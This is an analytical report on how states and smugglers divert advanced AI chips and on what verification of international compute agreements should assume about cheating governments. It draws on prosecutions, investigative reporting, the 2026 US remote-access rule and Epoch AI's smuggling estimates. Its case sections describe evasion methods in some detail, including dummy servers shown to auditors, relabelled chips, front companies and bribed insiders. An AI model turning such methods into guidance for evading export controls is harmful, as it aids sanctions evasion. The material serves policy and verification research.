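# State diversion of AI chips: what verification of compute agreements should assume about the adversary

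## AI chips, agreements to limit them, and what counts as diversion

State diversion of AI chips occurs when a government redirects advanced processors from a declared or permitted purpose to a hidden or forbidden one, or knowingly lets others do so. Chips can be diverted without being moved, for example when the operator of a declared data centre secretly uses it to train a banned system. Compute agreements are agreements between states that limit or monitor AI development through the chips it needs. Such an agreement fails if one party can secretly keep, obtain or make enough chips to break it. The people who draft it therefore have to decide what sort of cheat to plan for, because safeguards that stop a trader with a front company may not stop a government with a secret budget.

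Most of the evidence on diversion concerns China and US export controls, because that is what investigators and researchers have studied. The question of diversion applies just as much to the United States, which holds far more chips and so could leave more of them out of a declaration.

### What an AI chip is and how to count it

An AI chip is a processor built to do the many simultaneous calculations that AI requires. Training a modern model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor does. The usual reference point is the H100, which the US company Nvidia released in 2022. It performs roughly 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese counterpart.

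A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one such arithmetic operation. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP/s. A FLOP threshold is a total above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training size is an imperfect proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* partly because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule.

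The number of chips needed to reach a compute threshold is the total FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip completes during the run, which is its peak speed times the share of that speed it reaches in practice times the seconds available. Assuming a 40 per cent share and a 90-day run, one H100 completes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,200 of them and a run of 10²⁶ needs about 32,000. A project with only 3,200 chips could still finish the larger run in about two and a half years. Thresholds also become outdated as developers find training methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations, which Scher and Thiergart count among the core difficulties of verification.

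Since chips differ in speed, analysts add up their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half. The unit is convenient but rather rough, because it leaves out how fast a chip moves data to and from its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to fit under US export limits of the time. It has only about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, but its faster memory access suits it to inference (running finished models for users).

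### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs AI chips but does not own factories to make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the great majority of advanced AI chips designed outside China. It depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that an advanced AI chip needs to keep its processor busy. TSMC also does much of the packaging, which joins the processor and memory on a single base. Server makers mount the finished chips in machines, often eight to a machine, and operators install thousands of these machines in data centres with the power, cooling and cabling to run them as one system. China has a smaller supply chain of its own, in which Huawei designs the chips and the Chinese foundry SMIC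 manufactures them.

A limit on compute is conceivable because so few firms work at the early stages of chip production that new chips can be counted at a handful of sites. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason to track chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Another is distributed training, in which developers split one training run across many sites, none of which has to look large enough to matter.

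Tracking chips gets harder once server makers have shipped their machines, because the chips pass to resellers, cloud companies and other owners in many countries. An inspector then needs a chain of custody, which is an unbroken record of where each chip has been from the factory to its data centre. Nobody kept such a record for every chip already sold. The supply chain could also become less concentrated, because a state that learns to fabricate chips and stack memory at home no longer needs foreign suppliers for those steps.

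### Four routes to forbidden compute

A government that wanted computing power it had promised to do without could withhold chips it already has, obtain new ones from outside, make its own, or misuse the ones it has declared.

A state that keeps chips back would mostly do so at the initial declaration. The method that Scher and Thiergart describe first locates chips, through self-reports and physical inspection or through monitoring of fabrication plants, and then keeps the chips under watch with cameras or on-chip functions. A chip missed in the initial count may never come under watch. If a state owns a million H100-equivalents and its declaration is 98 per cent complete, 20,000 remain uncounted, and on the assumptions used above those could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. The same percentage gap hides more chips in a larger stock, so this route is a larger concern for inspectors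 in the United States than anywhere else.

Chips from abroad can arrive through smugglers or through front companies that buy them in a permitted country. A developer can also rent computing time abroad without obtaining any chips. The US Commerce Department restricted this practice on 19 November 2026, according to Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting. The new rules require licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing on advanced US chips to companies from countries of national security concern. They also cover shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which US officials regard as possible transit routes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had long relied on rented foreign capacity. It reportedly expected the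 gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all of that capacity. This estimate is second-hand and is the company's guess about its own delays, but it gives some idea of how much a developer can do with chips it does not own.

Making chips domestically is the slowest route and requires the most facilities and equipment, so few states could try it. A state might still choose it because the chips never cross a border or appear in a foreign seller's records. The government could build a factory in secret, or declare one and understate its output.

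Misuse of declared chips is different in kind from keeping back, buying in or making chips, which all end in hidden hardware. Inspectors know where declared chips are, and the deception concerns what the chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says the verifier must check that the declared uses of chips are what the operator claims and comply with the rules, that known data centres have no unexplained running time, and that nobody holds a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. A state that misuses declared chips has to get past the checks on what known data centres are doing, for instance by passing off a forbidden training run as ordinary service to customers.

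Governments can combine these routes, and distributed training makes this easier. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. An inspector who considered each source separately might tolerate a few thousand chips held back, a few thousand smuggled and a few thousand borrowed at night from a declared site.

### Who might cheat

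A threat model is a stated assumption about who may cheat, what they want, and what money, skill, access and legal power they have. For chip diversion, it helps to divide possible adversaries into four ranked levels.

| Actor | Aim | Resources | Access and legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers | Profit on resale | Enough cash to buy and move shipments | Resellers, freight agents, front companies |
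| Firms | Chips for their own models, or computing time to sell | A company budget, engineers, working data centres | Their own sites and staff, foreign subsidiaries, rented capacity |
| A government that tolerates diversion | Gains for its industry, with deniability | Mostly the money and skill of the firms it shields | Police, customs and prosecutors whom it can hold back |
| A government that directs diversion | A hidden project, meaning an AI effort it conceals from other parties | A state budget over many years | Closed sites, intelligence services, secrecy law, courts, power over witnesses |

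Deterring a government from diverting chips takes different measures from deterring a smuggler. A smuggler gives up when the likely penalty outweighs the profit, so fines, seizures and higher prices all deter him. A government that has decided it needs a hidden project can pay several times the market price and exempt its agents from punishment. Deterring it requires raising the chance that other states find out, and ensuring serious consequences if they do.

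Outsiders will often struggle to tell how involved a state is in diversion. Toleration and direction can both result in an absence of prosecutions, and they differ only by an order or a payment that the government has strong reason to conceal. The distinction still matters because tolerated firms must find their own money and suppliers, whereas a directed programme can use military sites and people experienced in keeping secrets.

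A state-directed programme can be harder to keep secret than private smuggling because more people know about it. It may well employ smugglers and firms, each of which adds people who know. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A trader can move a few hundred chips with few accomplices, but a government that hides tens of thousands needs builders, electricians, network engineers and researchers, and has to keep them quiet for years.

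Both studies plan for the most capable adversaries. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat verification come from well-resourced states, and they ask the reader to imagine the United States and China checking each other. Baker and colleagues ask for methods that work even against states determined to conceal a violation, but they consider only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of AI chips over several months. Because they have states in mind, Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres, and they doubt that an inspector could reliably tell what a chip is doing from outward signs such as its power consumption. They leave the design of a regime for less capable adversaries to future work.

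Planning for such a capable adversary has drawbacks. Most of the technical methods in Scher and Thiergart's survey still need years of research, and closer inspection exposes more commercial and military secrets. A government might refuse to sign an agreement designed to withstand everything a state could do, but one designed only to stop smugglers would do little to reassure a country that fears its rival's government. The choice of threat model therefore depends partly on how much risk the parties will accept.

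### Export controls and agreements

No binding compute agreement exists, and none of the US–China announcements described here would limit either country's chips. The nearest thing to an agreement is a dialogue on AI risks, which the two governments announced in September 2026 together with a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reported that the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026". UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as 27 November, but by 4 December no public report had confirmed that the meeting took place. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi also reached an understanding in November that humans must take part in military decisions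 that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks.

Nearly everything known about diversion comes from existing US export controls. They are a poor model of an agreement in one basic respect, because China never accepted them. A Chinese company that buys a smuggled Nvidia chip may be party to a breach of US law without breaking any promise its government made. Foreign inspectors have no right to enter its data centre, so US investigators rely on exporters' records, the cooperation of transit countries and whatever US intelligence agencies can learn.

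Under an agreement, the receiving state would have accepted inspection. It would have declared its chips and opened at least some of its sites, and the main suppliers would presumably be reporting their sales. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that nobody has built yet. For example, inspectors who can count the chips in a data centre do not need chips that report their own location. But the state would still control its own territory, courts and staff. It could delay inspectors, order a company to keep false records, or prosecute an engineer who reported violations. Baker and colleagues treat protecting whistleblowers from state suppression as a design problem that an agreement would have to solve.

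Evidence from export controls therefore needs adjusting before anyone applies it to an agreement. Some adjustments raise the estimate of what a cheating state could get away with, and others lower it. Once smuggled chips are across the border, the buyer can install them more or less openly, because nobody will come to check. A state that cheated on an agreement would have to hide the chips for their whole working life, along with their power supply and the people who run them. In this respect, the smuggling figures overstate what such a state could get away with.

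Other differences make the same figures too low. The buyers they cover could also get a good deal of computing lawfully, by renting it abroad or buying chips under licence. A government cut off from those sources would have more reason to pay for illegal chips. It would also have more to gain, because if every other party had stopped at the agreed limit, a hidden stock of chips that seems trivial beside today's data centres could put it ahead.

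Export controls govern sales across borders, so the evidence from them is mostly about chips obtained from abroad. It has some bearing on domestic production, which the controls have given China a reason to expand. Nobody has yet asked a state to declare all its AI chips and then checked the answer, so there is almost no direct experience with states withholding AI chips from a declaration or misusing declared ones. The closest substitute is the history of states that made false declarations about nuclear material or chemical weapons.

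Export controls could also affect a later agreement. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would need to consent to an agreement. Successful smuggling works against this by increasing the number of chips that inspectors would have to locate from scratch.

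## What court cases and investigations show about how chips are diverted

Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described several smuggling schemes in enough detail to show which safeguards the smugglers faced and how they got past them. The legal standing of these accounts varies, sometimes between defendants in the same case, because an indictment is an untested accusation and a guilty plea is an admission that covers only the conduct of the person who makes it. Journalists and research groups have found further evidence in loan filings, tenders and customs data, much of which no court has examined.

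### Supermicro and the dummy servers

The largest of these prosecutions concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that builds Nvidia chips into servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for the company's own use, and the company then had the servers repacked and sent to buyers in China.

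The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a figure on actual diversion only for the weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China, though news reports tend to give the $2.5 billion as the size of the scheme. If a server with eight chips cost between $250,000 and $500,000, roughly the price range in other reported sales, then $510 million bought about 8,000 to 16,000 chips. That is several times the 3,200 H100s needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The $2.5 billion would have bought 40,000 to 80,000 chips.

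Sending these servers to China required a licence from the US Commerce Department, which nobody involved had. Supermicro's compliance staff also wanted proof of who the end user was, and in August 2025 the company audited a warehouse where the intermediary claimed to be storing its purchases. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already left for China and that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some of these replicas when the Commerce Department came to inspect. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates that inspection to December 2025 and reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer.

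The Supermicro case suggests that inspectors who count chips in person, as Scher and Thiergart propose, would also have to check that the chips work, because a replica with a convincing label still cannot run a calculation. Inspectors can test a server far more easily in a working data centre than in a box in a warehouse. The defendants also had time to prepare because they knew an inspection was coming.

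The Justice Department's announcement does not explain what first alerted investigators. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies, but according to the indictment, the scheme had already been running since about October 2023.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Sun has now admitted part of the story, but the plea does not settle Liaw's role, and the dollar totals are still the prosecutors' figures. Supermicro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

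### Operation Gatekeeper

The traders investigated in Operation Gatekeeper, which was run from Texas, allegedly got their chips inside the United States. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, straw buyers got Nvidia chips by claiming they were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. Workers in US warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

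Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The case against them covers at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that would be a little over 5,000 chips. Not all of them arrived, because the total includes attempted exports and the authorities seized more than $50 million worth of chips during the operation. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

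The department also announced charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, which no court had tested at the time. Gong owned a technology company in New York, and Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large IT company in Beijing. Prosecutors allege that both conspired with employees of a logistics company in Hong Kong and an AI company in China, so the final buyer in this case seems to be commercial.

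The main obstacle was the export paperwork, which officials can compare with the goods only when they open a shipment. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that one shipment travelled through Singapore to Hong Kong in November 2024, and that Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. The activity in the case against Hsu continued for about three more months. Intercepting one small shipment evidently did not shut down the network, although it may well have helped investigators uncover it.

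### Taiwan's charges over 74 servers

The buyers in the Taiwanese case faced stricter checks and passed them with help from insiders at the companies doing the checking. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people over 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia B300 chips. Of those servers, 74 reached China, each with eight chips, for a total of nearly 600 chips. A B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so these chips were equivalent to perhaps 1,300 H100s.

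According to Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, a Singaporean report based on the prosecutors' statement, a buyer needed Nvidia's approval for a white list, then had to submit a statement of the end use and end user, which both Nvidia and Supermicro reviewed, and could not resell the machines. Larger orders also required an on-site check, and AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) puts the threshold at more than eight servers.

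According to the prosecutors, the organisers took control of a company in Japan to use as a transit point and got it onto the white list. A senior salesman at Supermicro's Taiwan office told them how the review worked, which let them prepare the right documents in advance. An Nvidia manager surnamed Chang (not the Chang in the US case) allegedly hid from his employer that the buyer was short of money and that a company in mainland China was making the payments. Others made it look as if the servers were running in a Taiwanese data centre.

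It seems to have taken little money to get this help. The organisers allegedly cleared $21.2 million after paying for the hardware, or about $287,000 per server. The two Supermicro employees received bonuses of roughly $63,000 and $84,000, which prosecutors describe as rewards for high sales. A government could easily offer an insider more, and could also threaten him or his family.

Of the 74 servers, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went straight to China and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers stopped another 56 on their way to Japan. Supermicro told AP that its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* reports that two of the nine defendants confessed to all charges. The accusations against the others remain untested. CNA also notes that exporting such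 servers to China is not a criminal offence in Taiwan, so the prosecutors had to rely on charges such as forgery and breach of trust. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* reports that Taiwan has not accused Nvidia itself of wrongdoing.

### Megaspeed, Aperia and the data centre in Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters found restricted Nvidia hardware through loan documents. Their account, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (The Straits Times), concerns the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre that local media say is designed for up to 800,000 servers. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The rack is about the size of a very large fridge and weighs more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's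 chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that these machines were too big to smuggle.

Another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, listed one server of the same Blackwell generation and 32 servers with older H200 chips. A third borrower pledged Supermicro and Dell servers from the H100's generation. Blackwell products have never been legal to send to China without a US licence, though it is unclear whether the Supermicro and Dell shipments had US approval. The documents describe no more than a few hundred chips in detail because they cover only hardware used to support loans, and they don't show how many other chips the site holds.

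The reporters entered the rack's serial number into a public warranty database and traced it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which declined to say who had bought it. Trade records also show that Kezhan received a shipment worth $11 million from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs form listed the goods as storage chassis, but they cost $264,108 each, which is far too much for storage chassis and about the price of servers with restricted chips.

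Several pieces of evidence connect the site to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang) founded in 2023. Shuoyao has confirmed that it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, and in 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the Shanghai project when describing its largest data centre. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, found that Megaspeed had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. That figure covers all the company's purchases, and nobody has shown how many of those chips ended up in China. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the Shanghai site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The US government put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026, citing a significant risk that it was involved in diversion,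 though such a listing needs far less proof than a conviction.

Some of the servers may have passed through Aperia, another Singaporean cloud company. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) reports that a source told Bloomberg some servers were first sold to an Aperia company. Singapore's police had announced in July 2026 that three Aperia companies would face fraud charges. The companies' officers allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of equipment ordered between November 2023 and February 2025. It is unclear whether those charges cover any of the servers in Shanghai.

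Nvidia had approved both Megaspeed and Aperia as partners, Megaspeed within four days of its creation. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US government inspections and hired an American law firm to count its chips. Even an accurate count of one company's chips would leave out its business partners' chips, so an inspector would need a chain of custody for each chip.

### What tenders and trade records add

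Prosecutors usually describe the people who sold and moved the chips, but researchers who work from public records can start with the Chinese organisations that tried to buy them. C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, did this in a study published on 9 September 2026. It used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users (C4ADS, 2026). In one, universities and research institutions, most of which are public bodies in China, buy the chips directly.

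In earlier work with the New York Times, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for restricted chips and servers containing them. Some of the buyers were on the US Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation. Foreign organisations on this list need special permission to receive American technology. Other buyers were large universities or laboratories with ties to the state. C4ADS also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers with restricted chips from Taiwan.

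*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses over 3,800 procurement records to trace 374 companies that supply China's military (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) and related institutions. The suppliers included state-owned enterprises and shell companies. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* counts 540 requests by military units and academies for specific chip models between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half were for the A100 or the A800, two Nvidia chips older than the H100.

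Tenders are better evidence of who wanted chips than of how many chips those buyers received. Costello concludes that the military went on acquiring restricted chips, but The Wire China cautions that these records do not show whether controlled items reached it. A supplier may have failed to deliver, or may have delivered stock already in China. The count also begins three years before the first US controls of 2022, so some of the requests were for chips that were legal to sell to China at the time.

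### Renting chips that stay abroad

When a Chinese company rents computing power abroad, the data centre runs the company's programs and sends back only the results. The chips stay where the exporter said they would be, so a customs check or a location check of the kind the US Chip Security Act calls for would find nothing wrong. To detect this diversion, an inspector has to find out who the data centre's customers are.

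Until November 2026, US law mostly did not restrict such rentals. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how Chinese companies could rent capacity in Southeast Asia and elsewhere on chips they could not lawfully import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules because the supplier sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance and calls the new rule a significant policy shift. BIS had earlier supported a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed such a law. That support may give opponents of the rule grounds to challenge it.

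BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. Anyone who exports the chips, passes them on or changes their use needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain foreign businesses. These are businesses whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries under a US arms embargo.

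The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each value it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. Under the earlier assumptions about training runs, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so a rental under the threshold could still support a serious project if the customer could wait that long.

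Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network. The definition does not obviously cover a customer who rents smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. The law firm expects the threshold and how sites are added up to be among the main subjects of public comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

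Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule covers rentals through an intermediary, and that chips already installed abroad can fall under it if the operator later starts serving restricted customers. Data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence.

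These provisions depend heavily on honest ownership records. A Chinese developer that rents in its own name is easy to identify, but one behind a foreign front company may not be, particularly if a government helps with the paperwork. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. Enforcers of that exemption have to know what the chips are computing as well as who is paying for them.

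The rule addresses physical smuggling by requiring a licence for shipments to five suspected transit countries, most of which appear in the known cases. Indonesia was the main transit point for the Taiwanese servers, and Hsu's chips went through Singapore. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors allege that three defendants sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and planned to route them through Thailand.

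Smugglers can still adapt. Japan, where the organisers of the Taiwanese scheme had their front company, is not one of the five. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them, although the American companies in Operation Gatekeeper show that a US address does not guarantee an honest buyer. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or further blacklisting. That threat concerns the transit countries, whose help the United States needs. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

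### Whether the Chinese state tolerates or directs diversion

In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that chip smuggling to China was mainly entrepreneurial. The prosecutions since then mostly support that view. The organisers in Taiwan allegedly worked for a profit on each server, and the US attorney in the Supermicro case said the defendants lied to drive sales and generate revenue. In announcing the Supermicro and Gatekeeper cases, prosecutors did not accuse any Chinese official or agency of taking part.

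There is now much more evidence about the buyers, and it makes state involvement harder to rule out. Public universities have bought restricted chips, according to C4ADS, and military academies have requested them in tenders that foreign researchers could read. An organisation that expected its government to object would be unlikely to publish such tenders. A leasing company wholly owned by a local government agency made one of the loans secured on hardware in Shanghai. Bloomberg reported that some Chinese lenders, including ones with government ties, knew that restricted hardware was entering the country and were willing to accept it as security.

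Sellers inside China have been just as open. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*, drawing on a 2025 Financial Times investigation, describes a company in Anhui province that sold racks of Nvidia's B200 chips for $489,000 each. The company and its affiliates had sold nearly $400 million worth since mid-May. Reselling the chips is lawful in China because the ban is American.

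This makes a good case that the Chinese state tolerates diversion, at least in the sense that public bodies know about it and the authorities let it continue. But China never accepted the US controls, so its tolerance now is weak evidence of what it would do under a treaty it had signed. It is better evidence of what Chinese companies would expect to get away with if their government did nothing to stop them.

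The evidence that the state directs diversion is weaker. If a military academy knowingly paid a supplier for smuggled chips, public money funded the purchase, and to that extent the state did more than tolerate smuggling. But several hundred requests spread over six years and many institutions look more like separate units buying for themselves than one programme with a plan and a budget. State investors also own shares in 7Road, the Chinese gaming company that set up Megaspeed. These shares may give officials influence, but they do not prove that officials ordered the purchase or movement of chips.

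The most direct claim of state involvement is that a person connected with Megaspeed was a Chinese spy. The Vanguard USA reports this allegation, citing TechCrunch, and other reporting identifies the person as one of the company's executives. Beijing denies it. Even if the allegation were true, the intelligence service might have wanted information about Nvidia or its customers rather than the chips. Showing that the state directed the company to acquire chips would take more specific evidence, such as an order to buy, a payment, or delivery to a government site.

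That kind of evidence might exist in the largest case without being public. The Justice Department refers to the final recipients of the Supermicro servers only as customers in China. If they were commercial AI developers, the case fits the entrepreneurial view quite well. If a military or intelligence body was among them, the same brokers, using the same warehouse, could have been working for the state, perhaps without knowing it.

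All these records are biased because they include only diversion that somebody noticed. Taiwanese customs officers stopped 56 of the 130 servers (43 per cent) in the Keelung case, but this is not a reliable guide to the general rate of detection, because a scheme in which they stopped none might never have led to charges. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, also assumes that the true total is probably higher than the documented cases suggest.

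Investigators have also relied on American sellers they could question, bank transfers, false shipping papers and employees who cooperated. Reporters found the Shanghai hardware because its owners wanted to borrow against it, but a government running its own operation would not need a loan. It might still buy the chips through ordinary brokers, and if the police caught one, the case would probably look like private smuggling.

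## What statistical estimates say about the number of unrecorded chips

Any estimate of total smuggling has to include a guess about the chips that nobody detected. The most detailed public estimate comes from a model that Epoch AI published in April 2026. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This covers chips that physically entered China and excludes computing time that Chinese companies rented abroad.

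Epoch estimated the same quantity in two ways, by counting chips that went missing abroad and by counting chips on sale in China. The two counts should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then be sold in China. Both counts depend on numbers that nobody knows well, so Epoch gave each number a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from every range and works out the total. The median and the interval come from the distribution of these totals.

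### Scaling up from alleged diversions

The count of missing chips starts from twelve cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them account for almost 90 per cent of that computing capacity: Supermicro, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000. The calculation then runs as follows:

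total smuggled = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch discounts the allegations because courts have not tested most of them and some of the chips may never have arrived. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers reached China. The Megaspeed figure is weaker because it is based on missing chips, which may not have been smuggled. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000 missing. Epoch lets the number that reached China vary from none to all 50,000. It also applies a general discount to every case, assuming that about 80 per cent of what prosecutors and reporters allege is accurate.

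Dividing the discounted figure by the detection rate gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. At a detection rate of 24.5 per cent, this median implies about 130,000 detected chips after the discounts, less than half the number alleged. Dividing the same 130,000 by other detection rates gives very different totals. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that a chip reaches 40 per cent of its peak speed.

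| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Time for all of them together to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | About 2 days |
| 24.5% | 530,000 | 5 to 6 days |
| 60% | 220,000 | About 13 days |
| 80% | 160,000 | About 18 days |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch based its estimate on studies of other crimes, which put detection at about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling resembles financial crime more than it resembles drug smuggling, because catching one repeat offender can expose all of his earlier deals. Epoch gives the 90 per cent range for the rate as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note, a difference that affects only the low end of the estimated total. Both upper limits fit poorly with Epoch's statement that the true total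 is almost certainly above 300,000, because with 130,000 detected chips, that would require a detection rate below about 43 per cent.

The analogy with tax and fraud is also weaker when the adversary is a state. Tax inspectors and fraud investigators can demand records from suspects, but US investigators cannot compel a buyer in China to provide them, and a government running the operation could pay or force those involved to stay silent. The detection rate borrowed from tax and fraud cases may therefore be too high for state-directed diversion, although the data do not show by how much.

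The eightfold spread in the totals matters less for the design of an agreement than it might seem, because even the smallest number of chips in the table could complete a very large training run in under three weeks if one project controlled them all. No known project does, and a government would first have to gather the chips from their many separate buyers or link them over a network.

### Scaling up from sellers in China

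The other count multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It draws on newspaper investigations of smuggled chips from 2024. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

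Based on this evidence and an earlier CNAS model, Epoch assumes that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, when reporters published fewer counts, it widens the range to 20 to 200 sellers. For April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20, it also allows for sellers as large as the Anhui company described earlier.

A middle case for 2024, with 75 sellers moving 1,600 chips each, comes to 120,000 chips. Multiplying the lowest values in these two ranges gives fewer than 8,000, and multiplying the highest gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, since each requires both ranges to be at their limits, but they explain why the interval for this count is so broad.

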